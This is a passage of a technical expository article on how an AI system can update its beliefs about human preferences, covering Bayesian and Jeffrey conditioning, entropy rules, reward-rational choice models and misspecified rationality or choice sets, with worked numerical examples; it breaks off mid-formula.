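# How an AI should update on constraint-like evidence about what humans want

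## Constraints, observations and three rules for updating

Belief updating means revising probabilities in light of new evidence. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility. After observing something, it uses Bayes's theorem to calculate a posterior, which gives the updated probabilities. An AI system can use the same method to learn what a person wants. Each of its hypotheses is a complete account of what the person might want, and it shifts probability among them as the person makes choices.

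*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines a flight-booking task. The user weighs departure time, duration, number of stops and price, but the assistant isn't told the weights. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user liked best and updates its probabilities over the possible weights. A language model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the users' true choices. The only evidence in this task is the user's choices, and each hypothesis about the weights assigns a probability to each possible choice.

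People also give evidence by stating a condition that the AI's probabilities should meet, such as an average or the probability of one thing given another. Such a condition is called a constraint, and it is not obvious how to apply Bayes's theorem to it. The literature contains three main responses. The maximum entropy rule picks the most spread-out distribution that meets the constraint. The minimum relative entropy rule picks the one that meets it while departing least from the prior. The third response keeps Bayes's theorem but expands the space of possibilities to include the person sending the message.

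### A message that is not an event

In an invented example, an AI assistant has to write a report for a reader it knows nothing about. She may want it brief or thorough, with or without tables, which makes four hypotheses. The assistant gives each a probability of 1/4. A colleague who knows the reader then writes, "If she wants the thorough version, the odds are 3 to 1 that she wants tables."

In probability theory, an event is a set of possibilities. It is true if the actual possibility belongs to the set and false otherwise. Four hypotheses form sixteen sets, and the colleague's message corresponds to none of them. If the reader wants a thorough report, whether with or without tables, that fact does not make "3 to 1" true or false. Conditioning on a set also cannot produce those odds, because it only deletes the hypotheses outside the set and leaves the others in their old proportions.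 The two thorough hypotheses started equal, so conditioning on any set either keeps them equal or deletes at least one of them.

Yu (2025) draws the same contrast with a die in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. "The roll was odd" is an event in the space of six outcomes, but "the expected value of a roll is 5" is not.

The message fixes the ratio of thorough with tables to thorough without tables at 3 to 1. Let t be the assistant's new probability that the reader wants the thorough version. Thorough with tables then has probability 3t/4, thorough without tables has t/4, and the two brief hypotheses share the remaining 1 − t. The two thorough hypotheses have probabilities 0.375 and 0.125 if t is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 if t is 0.4, and 0.45 and 0.15 if t is 0.6. All three values of t are consistent with what the colleague wrote. The probability of the thorough version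 was 0.5 before the message, and the wording doesn't settle whether it should stay there, rise or fall. Philosophers have argued over a problem of exactly this form since van Fraassen (1981) presented it in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* as a story about a soldier lost on a training exercise.

All this assumes that the assistant trusts the colleague enough to adopt the colleague's odds as its own. Grünwald and Halpern make such trust part of their definitions in *Updating Probabilities*, where an observation of this sort is accurate if the stated probabilities are correct conditional on the agent having received it.

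### Three meanings of "constraint"

The word has at least three uses in discussions of AI and human preferences, and only one of them makes trouble for Bayes's theorem.

Some constraints limit what the person might want. If the colleague writes "she never wants tables in a brief report", that rules out one of the four hypotheses and raises the probability of each of the others to 1/3. The assistant can condition on this constraint because it is a set of hypotheses, and therefore an event.

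Others limit the AI's probabilities, such as the 3 to 1 message or "you're too sure about the tables, treat it as fifty-fifty". This kind of feedback is becoming common in preference learning. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that, after each choice a person makes between two responses, shows in plain language what it would infer from the choice and asks the person to affirm or edit each inference. The person therefore corrects the system's beliefs as well as supplying choices. The system turns these corrections into a prior that pulls its estimate of the person's preferences toward them with adjustable strength, whereas a strict constraint would require the estimate to match them.

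A third sort of constraint limits the AI's behaviour, as in "whatever she asks for, leave the clients' names out." Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in this sense. Its "hard constraints", which include never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, act as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". An AI under such a limit need not change its probabilities about what a user wants, and it can decline a request even when it is certain the user wants it.

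A single sentence can serve more than one of these purposes. If the reader writes "keep it under two pages", the assistant may take this as a limit on the document it delivers, as evidence that she dislikes long reports, or as both. The difference matters when she commissions her next report. If the assistant took the sentence only as a limit, it still thinks she is as likely as before to want a thorough version, and has reason to ask whether she does.

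### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Write P for the prior and Q for the posterior. For an event E with positive prior probability, conditioning is the rule

Q(h) = P(h | E) = P(h) / P(E) if h belongs to E, and Q(h) = 0 otherwise.

If the assistant learns for certain that the reader wants the thorough version, P(E) is 1/2 and the probability of each thorough hypothesis rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

Often the evidence e is something that happens in the world, and each hypothesis only makes it more or less probable. The rule then takes its more familiar form:

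Q(h) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′), with the sum over all hypotheses h′.

Suppose the reader looks at two sample pages and picks the one with a table, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she wants tables and 0.2 if she does not. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 for each hypothesis with tables and 0.05 for each without. These products sum to 0.5 over all the hypotheses, so the posteriors are 0.4 and 0.1. This is still conditioning on an event, but in a larger space whose members specify both what the reader wants and which page she picks.

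Words can be used as evidence in the same way. *QuickLAP* (2025) presents a method for robots that learn from physical corrections and spoken comments together. The method assigns a probability to the comment given each possible set of preferences, then updates by Bayes's theorem. To treat the colleague's message like this, the assistant would need to know how probable those exact words were under each of the four hypotheses. That depends on the colleague's protocol, the rule by which a speaker picks what to say in each situation. For the odds to come out at 3 to 1, the message must be three times as probable if the reader wants a thorough report with tables as if she wants a thorough report without them. The assistant can only guess how probable the message would be if she wanted a brief report, and t depends on that guess.

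Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Jeffrey's own example was an observation by candlelight. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be a partition, that is, a division of the hypotheses into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and suppose the evidence gives the cells new probabilities q₁, …, qₙ that sum to 1. Then

Q(h) = q₁ P(h | A₁) + … + qₙ P(h | Aₙ).

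Suppose the colleague phones on a bad line, and the assistant is 70% confident that the word it heard was "thorough". The cells are thorough and brief, with new probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The two hypotheses in each cell remain equally likely, so the posteriors are 0.35 for each thorough hypothesis and 0.15 for each brief one. If the line had been clear, the thorough cell would have had probability 1 and the rule would have reduced to conditioning.

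The formula assumes that the probabilities conditional on each cell do not change, an assumption that *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) treats as central to the rule. This is reasonable for a crackle on the line, since noise in the word "thorough" has no bearing on tables. It would be wrong if the colleague had added that auditors were going to check the figures.

Jeffrey's rule cannot determine how to update on the 3 to 1 message either. The natural cells would be thorough with tables, thorough without tables, and brief, and the message gives the ratio of the first two but not the probability of any of the three. The rule could carry out the update with any value of t. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) points out that Jeffrey's rule can turn a uniform distribution into any other distribution, so the result depends on which probabilities are fed in.

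### Entropy and relative entropy

The two entropy rules are ways of choosing those numbers. The Shannon entropy of a distribution Q is

H(Q) = −Σ Q(h) ln Q(h),

where a hypothesis with probability zero contributes nothing. Claude Shannon introduced it as a measure of the information missing from a distribution. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally probable. The assistant's uniform prior has entropy ln 4, or about 1.386. After the bad phone call, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the entropy is about 1.304.

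Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

For the phone call this is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082. It is zero only when Q and P are identical. The order of P and Q matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Exchanging them here gives about 0.087. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a hypothesis that P had ruled out, so an agent that minimises it can never raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. Conditioning has the same limitation.

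Let C be the set of all distributions that satisfy a constraint. The maximum entropy rule is to adopt the member of C with the highest H(Q). *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) gives the simplest illustration, a die with no constraint on its probabilities, for which the rule makes all six faces equally probable. The answer may therefore depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The minimum relative entropy rule, which van Fraassen calls infomin, is to adopt the member of C with the lowest D(Q‖P). Grünwald and Halpern note that there is exactly one such member whenever C is closed and convex. C is convex if any mixture of two distributions in C is also in C.

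Constraints on an average are convex. Van Fraassen observes that certainty in an event, new probabilities for a partition, a conditional probability and posterior odds can all be rewritten as constraints of this kind. For the colleague's message, let g equal 1 for thorough with tables, 0 for thorough without tables and 3/4 for both brief hypotheses. The average of g is 3/4 exactly when the odds within the thorough hypotheses are 3 to 1 in favor of tables.

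The solution for an average has a simple form, which a Lagrange multiplier brings out. Number the hypotheses i = 1, …, n, with priors pᵢ and posteriors qᵢ, and let the constraint be that the average of g equals m. The task is to minimise Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) while keeping Σ qᵢ gᵢ = m and Σ qᵢ = 1. Attach a multiplier to each condition and form

L = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − λ(Σ qᵢ gᵢ − m) − μ(Σ qᵢ − 1).

At the minimum the derivative of L with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

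ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1 − λgᵢ − μ = 0.

Solve for qᵢ, and choose μ so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λgᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ pⱼ exp(λgⱼ).

The update multiplies each prior probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results. The remaining multiplier, λ, is set so that the average of g equals m. Only one value of λ does this, provided m lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of g and no prior is zero, because the average always rises as λ increases. Relative entropy is a convex function of Q, so the point where the derivatives vanish is the minimum. If there are several averages to satisfy, the exponent becomes a sum with one multiplier for each.

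To apply the formula, suppose the four reports would run to one page (brief, no tables), two (brief, tables), three (thorough, no tables) and four (thorough, tables), and the colleague says to expect three pages on average. The prior average is 2.5. Let x = exp(λ), so that each extra page multiplies a hypothesis's probability by x. The condition on the average becomes x³ − x − 2 = 0, which gives x ≈ 1.521 and posteriors of about 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42. The colleague mentioned neither thoroughness nor tables, yet the assistant now assigns a probability of about 0.70 to a thorough report and 0.60 to one with tables. In the same way, the rule returns a definite t for the 3 to 1 message.

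### Where the rules agree

On a partition, minimum relative entropy gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule, and the reason is visible once one splits the relative entropy into two parts. The probability of a hypothesis is the probability of its cell times its probability within the cell. Make that substitution for both P and Q inside the logarithm, and the sum separates:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln( qᵢ / P(Aᵢ) ) + Σ qᵢ D( Q(· | Aᵢ) ‖ P(· | Aᵢ) ),

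where qᵢ is again the new probability of the cell Aᵢ. The constraint fixes the first part, so there is nothing to choose there. The second part measures change inside the cells. It cannot be negative, and it is zero if the probabilities within every cell that keeps some probability stay in proportion. That is Jeffrey's rule. In the phone-call example the first part alone comes to 0.082, the whole of the relative entropy.

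Conditioning follows as the special case with two cells, E and its complement, whose new probabilities are 1 and 0. If the assistant learns that the reader wants the thorough version, splitting the probability evenly between the two thorough hypotheses gives a relative entropy of ln 2, about 0.693. A split of 0.6 to 0.4 also satisfies the constraint but has a higher relative entropy, 0.713.

Maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy give the same result when the prior is uniform. With n equally probable hypotheses, D(Q‖P) = ln n − H(Q), so the distribution with the lowest relative entropy is the one with the highest entropy. With any other prior, the two rules can give different results. Suppose the reader picked the sample page with a table before the bad phone call, so the assistant already assigns probability 0.4 to each hypothesis with tables and 0.1 to each without when the call comes.

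| | Thorough, tables | Thorough, no tables | Brief, tables | Brief, no tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Minimum relative entropy | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Maximum entropy, given the call alone | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The maximum entropy rule doesn't use a prior, so applying it here discards what the assistant learned from the sample page. The two rules agree again if the user remembers to enter the earlier evidence as a second constraint, that tables have probability 0.8.

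Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities* (the same title as Grünwald and Halpern's paper), take the agreement on events and partitions as evidence of a single theory of inference, with Bayes's rule and Jeffrey's rule as special cases. They credit the result for Bayes's rule to P. M. Williams. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) likewise treats Bayes's rule and entropy minimisation as update procedures of the same kind, and recovers ordinary conditioning from the constraint that an event has probability 1.

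*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) rejects this reading of Jeffrey's rule as "fundamentally misguided". An agent who uses the rule properly has first judged that the evidence does not change the probabilities within each cell. An agent who minimises relative entropy gets the same numbers without making that judgement, even when it would be false, as with the colleague who mentions auditors. The paper adds that when the evidence sets only lower bounds on probabilities, rather than exact values for the cells of a partition, the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule need not minimise relative entropy.

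The objection does not affect the arithmetic, but it weakens the inference from shared answers to a shared justification. Van Fraassen was cautious for a related reason. He gave three reasons to favour infomin: it agrees with conditioning, it agrees with Jeffrey's rule, and it keeps an agent from jumping to conclusions if relative entropy is the right measure of information. He thought this last assumption was the weak part of the case, and proposed testing infomin on constraints that the older rules do not cover, beginning with conditional probabilities and odds.

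## Pairwise comparisons read as limits on a reward function

People often tell an AI system what they want by saying "I prefer A to B". *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats such preferences as one of three main sources a system can learn its goals from, along with demonstrations and goal states. Developers of language models rely on them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

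An AI can use Bayes's theorem to update on a person's choice of A over B, because the choice limits what the person might want. The 3 to 1 message instead limits the AI's probabilities. The comparison still looks like a constraint, because it seems to require that A score at least as high as B.

### From a preference to an inequality

A reward function gives each outcome a numerical score that stands for what the person wants. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the assistant scores a report as

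r = w₁ × (number of pages) + w₂ × (number of tables)

and doesn't know the weights. Each pair (w₁, w₂) is then a hypothesis. The reader says she prefers report A, with four pages and one table, to report B, with three pages and three tables. If she never makes mistakes, 4w₁ + w₂ is at least 3w₁ + 3w₂, which simplifies to w₁ ≥ 2w₂. An extra page is worth at least as much to her as two extra tables.

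In the plane with axes w₁ and w₂, the hypotheses that satisfy the inequality lie on the line w₁ = 2w₂ or on one side of it. These hypotheses form a set, so the inequality is an event, and conditioning and minimum relative entropy both rule out the hypotheses on the other side.

A second comparison cuts the plane along another line and leaves a wedge. Comparisons read this way can't determine the size of the weights, however many there are, because if (2, 0.5) satisfies such an inequality, so does (20, 5).

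### Reward-rational choice

The hard reading, as one might call it, has no room for mistakes. The alternative is to treat her choice as something that happens with a probability that depends on her reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general model of this sort. It requires a set C of options that the person could have chosen, and a rule that translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score. The probability that she picks option c is

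P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best. For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

If option A's reward is 1 higher than option B's, a person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

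Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by maximum entropy, assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a fixed amount on average. Maximum entropy describes how the person chooses, and the AI then updates by ordinary conditioning on the choice she made.

The model extends to feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so she has in effect compared the robot staying where it is with the robot finishing what it was doing.

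### Many kinds of feedback, one kind of inequality

The probability of the chosen option c* divided by that of a rival c is exp(β(r(c*) − r(c))). Under any hypothesis that scores the rival higher, this ratio falls to zero as β grows, and so does the probability of her actual choice. In the limit, the only hypotheses left are those under which no available option scores higher than c*.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this limit to put four kinds of feedback into the same form. Let Φ be the list of feature totals for a course of action, with later steps discounted. With a linear reward, each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities

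w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0.

| Feedback | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The preferred course of action | The other one shown |
| Demonstration | The course the person demonstrates | Every other course from the same start |
| Correction | The corrected course | The robot's original course |
| Emergency stop | Halting and staying put | Carrying on to the end |

The paper measures the remaining uncertainty as the volume of weights that satisfy every inequality. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest volume because each one rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume because they can rank any two courses of action. Demonstrations and corrections only rank courses that share a starting point, and an emergency stop only concerns the rest of one course.

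Even unlimited feedback may not be enough if it all comes from one environment. If both reports in every pair have the same number of tables, the reader's choices can't show what she thinks of tables. Larian and colleagues prove this more generally and propose a teaching method that first picks environments whose inequalities complement one another, then picks the feedback within them. In gridworlds the teacher had not used, the learned rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward would have produced. Uniformly sampled feedback under the same budget did worse for every feedback type.

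### What a tie does to the limit

The noisy reading does not quite become the hard one as β grows. Suppose the reader picks A, and three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, equal to it, or 1 lower.

| | A better by 1 | Tie | B better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hard reading | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Noisy reading, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
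| Noisy reading, β = 5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| Noisy reading, β → ∞ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

At β = 1, her choice has probability 0.731, 0.5 and 0.269 under the three hypotheses. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives the third row of numbers. As β grows, the probabilities approach 1, 1/2 and 0, so the normalized values approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The two readings differ because they condition on different events. The hard reading conditions on "A is at least as good as B", which is true if the two are tied. The noisy reading conditions on "she picked A", which happens only half the time if they are tied. The hard reading therefore treats a tie as if it guaranteed that she picks A, which can't be right for a forced choice because the same reasoning would also guarantee that she picks B. The hard reading would be correct if the assistant had asked "Is A at least as good as B?" and an infallible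 reader had said yes.

When the weights vary continuously, exact ties usually have probability zero and the discrepancy vanishes. It matters when the AI assigns a non-negligible probability to the person being indifferent. If she independently picks A ten times in a row, the probability of a tie is still 1/2 on the hard reading, but it falls to 1/1025 in the high-β limit, because an indifferent person would make those ten choices with probability only 1/1024.

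### Comparisons that conflict

Suppose a person picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, although her preferences haven't changed. If the assistant treats each choice as a strict inequality, no hypothesis satisfies both, and conditioning on them would mean dividing by zero. If it allows ties, only a hypothesis that gives A and B equal reward fits both choices, so two inconsistent answers make the assistant certain that she is indifferent. If it has no such hypothesis, it again has none left. A cycle, in which she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, causes the same problem.

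On the noisy reading at β = 1, the two choices together have probability 0.197 if A is better, 0.25 if they tie and 0.197 if B is better. The posteriors are 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31, so the assistant leans slightly towards a tie, and a third choice can still move it either way.

Take the odds that A is better by 1 against B being better by 1. Each choice of A multiplies these odds by exp(β) and each choice of B divides them by the same factor, so opposite votes cancel. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to several trainers who label an agent's actions right or wrong. If a trainer gives correct feedback with probability C, each net vote for an action multiplies its weight by C/(1 − C). The system estimates C for each trainer as the feedback arrives. A trainer with C near 1/2 has almost no influence,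 and the votes of a trainer who is usually wrong count in reverse.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

If pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is given, their likelihoods multiply. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, built a system on this principle that learns from four kinds of feedback:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula above.
- Demonstrations follow the same exponential formula applied to single actions, with each action scored by the best total reward obtainable after taking it.
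- Ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 depend on which of five bands the total reward falls into, with some noise at the boundaries.
- Emergency stops become more probable as the agent's mistakes accumulate, with recent mistakes counting for more.

Computing the exact posterior would take too long, so one neural network approximates it by outputting a mean and a variance for the reward at each step, and a second estimates the long-run value of actions. Training raises the probability of the feedback while penalising the approximation's relative entropy from the prior. If the approximation could take any form and the penalty had its standard weight, the optimum would be the exact posterior.

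The team simulated the feedback in six environments and scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where 0 matched random action and 100 matched training on the true reward. In a gridworld with a cliff, each kind of feedback was first used alone: 64 comparisons scored 59.2, one demonstration 80.4, 64 ratings 41.1 and 256 stops 84.1. All four together scored 100. Across the six environments, the combination scored between 93.5 and 100. Learning a separate reward from each kind of feedback and averaging the results did much worse, scoring 54.9 in the cliff world.

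Some of this advantage came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total at 64 items of feedback in another gridworld, comparisons alone scored 74.5 and a mixture of all four kinds scored 46.3. Multiplying likelihoods lets a system use whatever feedback it has, but dividing a fixed number of items among every kind is not necessarily best.

### Getting β wrong

Choice probabilities depend on β and the reward only through their product. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses this by attaching payments to some extra comparisons. Its model assumes that the value of money to the person is known, so her willingness to give up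 money for a better option shows how large her rewards are, which then determines β.

If the scale of the reward is free, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong β does harm when something else sets the scale, such as a prior over the weights, or when the AI combines several kinds of feedback and the ratio of their β values determines how much each counts. In the example with three hypotheses, a single choice of A at β = 1 leaves a probability of 0.18 that B is better. An AI that wrongly assumes β = 5 would put that probability at 0.004, although a person with β = 1 who prefers B by 1 would pick A 27% of the time.

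This suggests that overestimating β is the more dangerous error when data are scarce, and some experimental evidence supports it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated experts at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained their system on each expert under each of the four assumed values. They used 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds. With little data, the system did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it was. Overall, a slight underestimate hurt performance less than an overestimate, though the effect changed with the amount of data.

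Baur and colleagues tested a more extreme error by generating comparisons at β = 0.01 and having the system assume β = 5. In a gridworld with sparse rewards, the score from comparisons alone fell from 80 to 20, while the score from all four kinds of feedback fell only from 100 to 90. Doing the same with demonstrations cut the combined score to 50. These figures overstate the harm from assuming the wrong β, because choices at β = 0.01 are close to coin flips and even a system with the right β could have learned little from them.

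### Errors that no value of β can describe

A low β describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose one answer is correct, another is wrong but tempting, and three in four annotators pick the wrong one. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's is −ln 3/β, or about −1.1/β. Changing β changes the size of this gap, but the wrong answer gets the higher reward for every positive β.

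Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, using questions designed to trigger cognitive biases and simulated labels that preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. They then had a second language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and set a lower β for the suspect choices. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. The gain depended on how well the second model detected each bias. Accuracy improved by at most one percentage point for the four biases it detected less than 55% of the time.

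This remedy is not strictly Bayesian. Because β depends on which answer the annotator picked, the probabilities of the two possible picks no longer sum to 1, so the formula is better understood as a way of weighting the data. A proper likelihood would model the bias directly, perhaps as a bonus the annotator mentally gives the tempting answer. Someone must also decide what counts as a bias, and the paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

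Some patterns of preference don't fit any reward function. In a constructed example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), people prefer response b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. In the same example, a weighted average of the true preferences favours one group of responses, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards give that group the lower average score.

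So what an AI can infer depends heavily on its assumptions about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the AI assumes only that her average shortfall from the best actions shrinks to zero over time, it can learn her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she follows the exponential choice formula, it can have guarantees about the whole reward function. But she would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to follow that formula exactly, and people can't do that.

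### Getting the alternatives wrong

The sum in the choice formula runs over everything the person could have chosen, and the AI may have the wrong list. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. But the shopper considered only one packet, so every hypothesis gives the purchase probability 1 and the robot should learn nothing from it.

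The paper sorts such errors by how the two lists overlap and by whether the best option was available to the person, then simulates them in gridworlds with lava. Some errors cancel out. When both lists contained the best option, a robot whose list was too short lost 0.04 on average compared with one that had the right list, and a robot whose list was too long gained 0.04.

The worst results, an average loss of 2.059, came when each list had options that the other lacked and the best option was only on the robot's. The median loss was zero, so a few large losses account for the average. In those cases, the person chose the best of the bad options on her list, which was also the worst option on the robot's. The robot concluded that she wanted long routes through lava, when she wanted the opposite.

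Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list, which makes this worst case less likely, although the peanut example shows that a list can also be too long. Pairwise comparisons avoid most of the problem because the AI supplies both options, though it still has to assume that the person looked at both.

Lowering β, adding a term for a known bias, or improving the list of alternatives changes the probability of a choice under each hypothesis, and Bayes's theorem still applies. Learning from comparisons therefore requires a good model of how people choose, but not a new update rule.

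## A reported average: Jaynes's loaded die and the case for maximum entropy

Evidence about what people want often reaches an AI as an average. The standard example of updating on an average comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, the best-known advocate of the maximum entropy rule. In it, someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5. A fair die would average about 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next toss?

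The same question arises if many users have rated a feature from 1 to 6, and the developers tell an AI assistant only that the average was 4.5. The assistant is trying to predict how the next user will feel about it. An average of 4.5 could mean that 30% of users hate the feature and gave it a 1 while the rest gave it a 6, or that half gave it a 4, half gave it a 5, and nobody hates it.

### The maximum entropy answer

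The rule takes 4.5 as the expected value of the next toss and looks for the most spread-out distribution with that expected value. By the exponential formula for averages, each extra spot multiplies a face's probability by the same factor x:

qᵢ = xⁱ / (x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶).

The expected value is 4.5 when the sum of (i − 4.5)xⁱ over the six faces is zero. Multiplying by 2 and dividing by x turns this into

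3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

The only positive solution is x ≈ 1.449, so the multiplier λ = ln x is about 0.371. The probabilities are then:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

An assistant that followed the rule would estimate about a 35% chance that the next user rates the feature 6 and a 5% chance that they rate it 1.

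### Jaynes's own argument

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. To meet it, they need a rule that turns information into a single distribution. Jaynes limits the rule to "testable" information, such as "the expected value is 4.5", meaning information for which we can clearly determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with it.

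Many distributions match the reported average of 4.5, and Jaynes picks the one with the highest entropy because it assumes the least beyond what the agent knows. Giving faces 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each would also match the average, but it would rule out the other four faces without any evidence against them.

Jaynes didn't expect the rule's predictions to always match observed frequencies, and he thought the rule was most useful when they didn't. If the next thousand users gave far more 1s than the rule predicts, the developers would learn that something besides the average was shaping the ratings.

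This argument for caution is appealing, but it depends on the premise that entropy is the right measure of how little we assume when we choose a distribution. Later defenders tried to do without that premise.

### The Shore–Johnson axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked what any reasonable rule for updating on expected values would have to be like. They supposed that the rule works by minimising some function of the prior and the new distribution, and imposed four axioms:

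- **Uniqueness.** A given prior and constraint lead to only one answer.
- **Invariance.** The answer does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the possibilities.
- **System independence.** If an agent has separate information about two independent systems, it gets the same result by updating on each alone as by updating on both together.
- **Subset independence.** If the information concerns separate subsets of the possibilities, the agent gets the same probabilities within a subset whether it updates that subset alone or the whole space.

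They concluded that only minimum relative entropy satisfies all four. With a uniform prior, as for the die, it gives the same result as maximum entropy. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, later argued that a single principle of common sense is enough to characterise the rule, within a "rather narrow context".

Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics, argues in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997) that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or need unreasonably strong assumptions. The disagreement centres on system independence. Suppose the assistant learns the average rating for speed and the average rating for accuracy. If it knows that the two ratings are independent, it shouldn't matter whether it handles them separately or together. But the proof also requires the updated ratings to be independent whenever the information about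 them comes separately, even though neither average rules out a correlation.

Uffink shows that the reasonable part of the axioms allows a family of rules, each of which maximises one of the Rényi entropies. These generalise Shannon's entropy with an adjustable parameter called the order. At order 2, with a uniform prior, the rule minimises the sum of the squared probabilities. For Jaynes's die, this makes the probabilities rise in equal steps: 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. The relative version of this rule also agrees with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, so agreement with those older rules cannot single out relative entropy.

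### Caticha's derivation

Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, accepts that the details of Shore and Johnson's derivation had drawn criticism and offers another. It begins with a principle of minimal updating, according to which an agent should change its beliefs only as far as new information requires. Three axioms follow:

- Information that does not concern some region of the possibilities leaves the probabilities conditional on that region unchanged.
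- A change of coordinates does not affect which distributions the rule prefers.
- If two systems are known to be independent, treating them separately or jointly gives the same answer.

These axioms, applied to two systems, leave a one-parameter family of entropies. These entropies rank distributions the same way as the Rényi entropies, so this is the family Uffink described. Caticha then considers a very large number of independent, identical systems. The theory of large samples already fixes how often each state will occur in that case, and only the logarithmic relative entropy agrees with it.

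A critic can still ask why a rule for one system should take its form from a large collection. *Entropic Inference* (Caticha 2012) defends the method on practical grounds, arguing that it should be generally applicable and that an agent should preserve independence until it has information to the contrary. Someone who thinks the assistant should stay open to a correlation between speed and accuracy can consistently reject the independence requirement. The case for maximum entropy therefore depends heavily on what large samples show.

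### Counting sequences

A toss sequence is a list of results in order, such as 6, 3, 5, 4. For n tosses in which face i has frequency fᵢ, the number of possible sequences is

n! / ((nf₁)! (nf₂)! … (nf₆)!),

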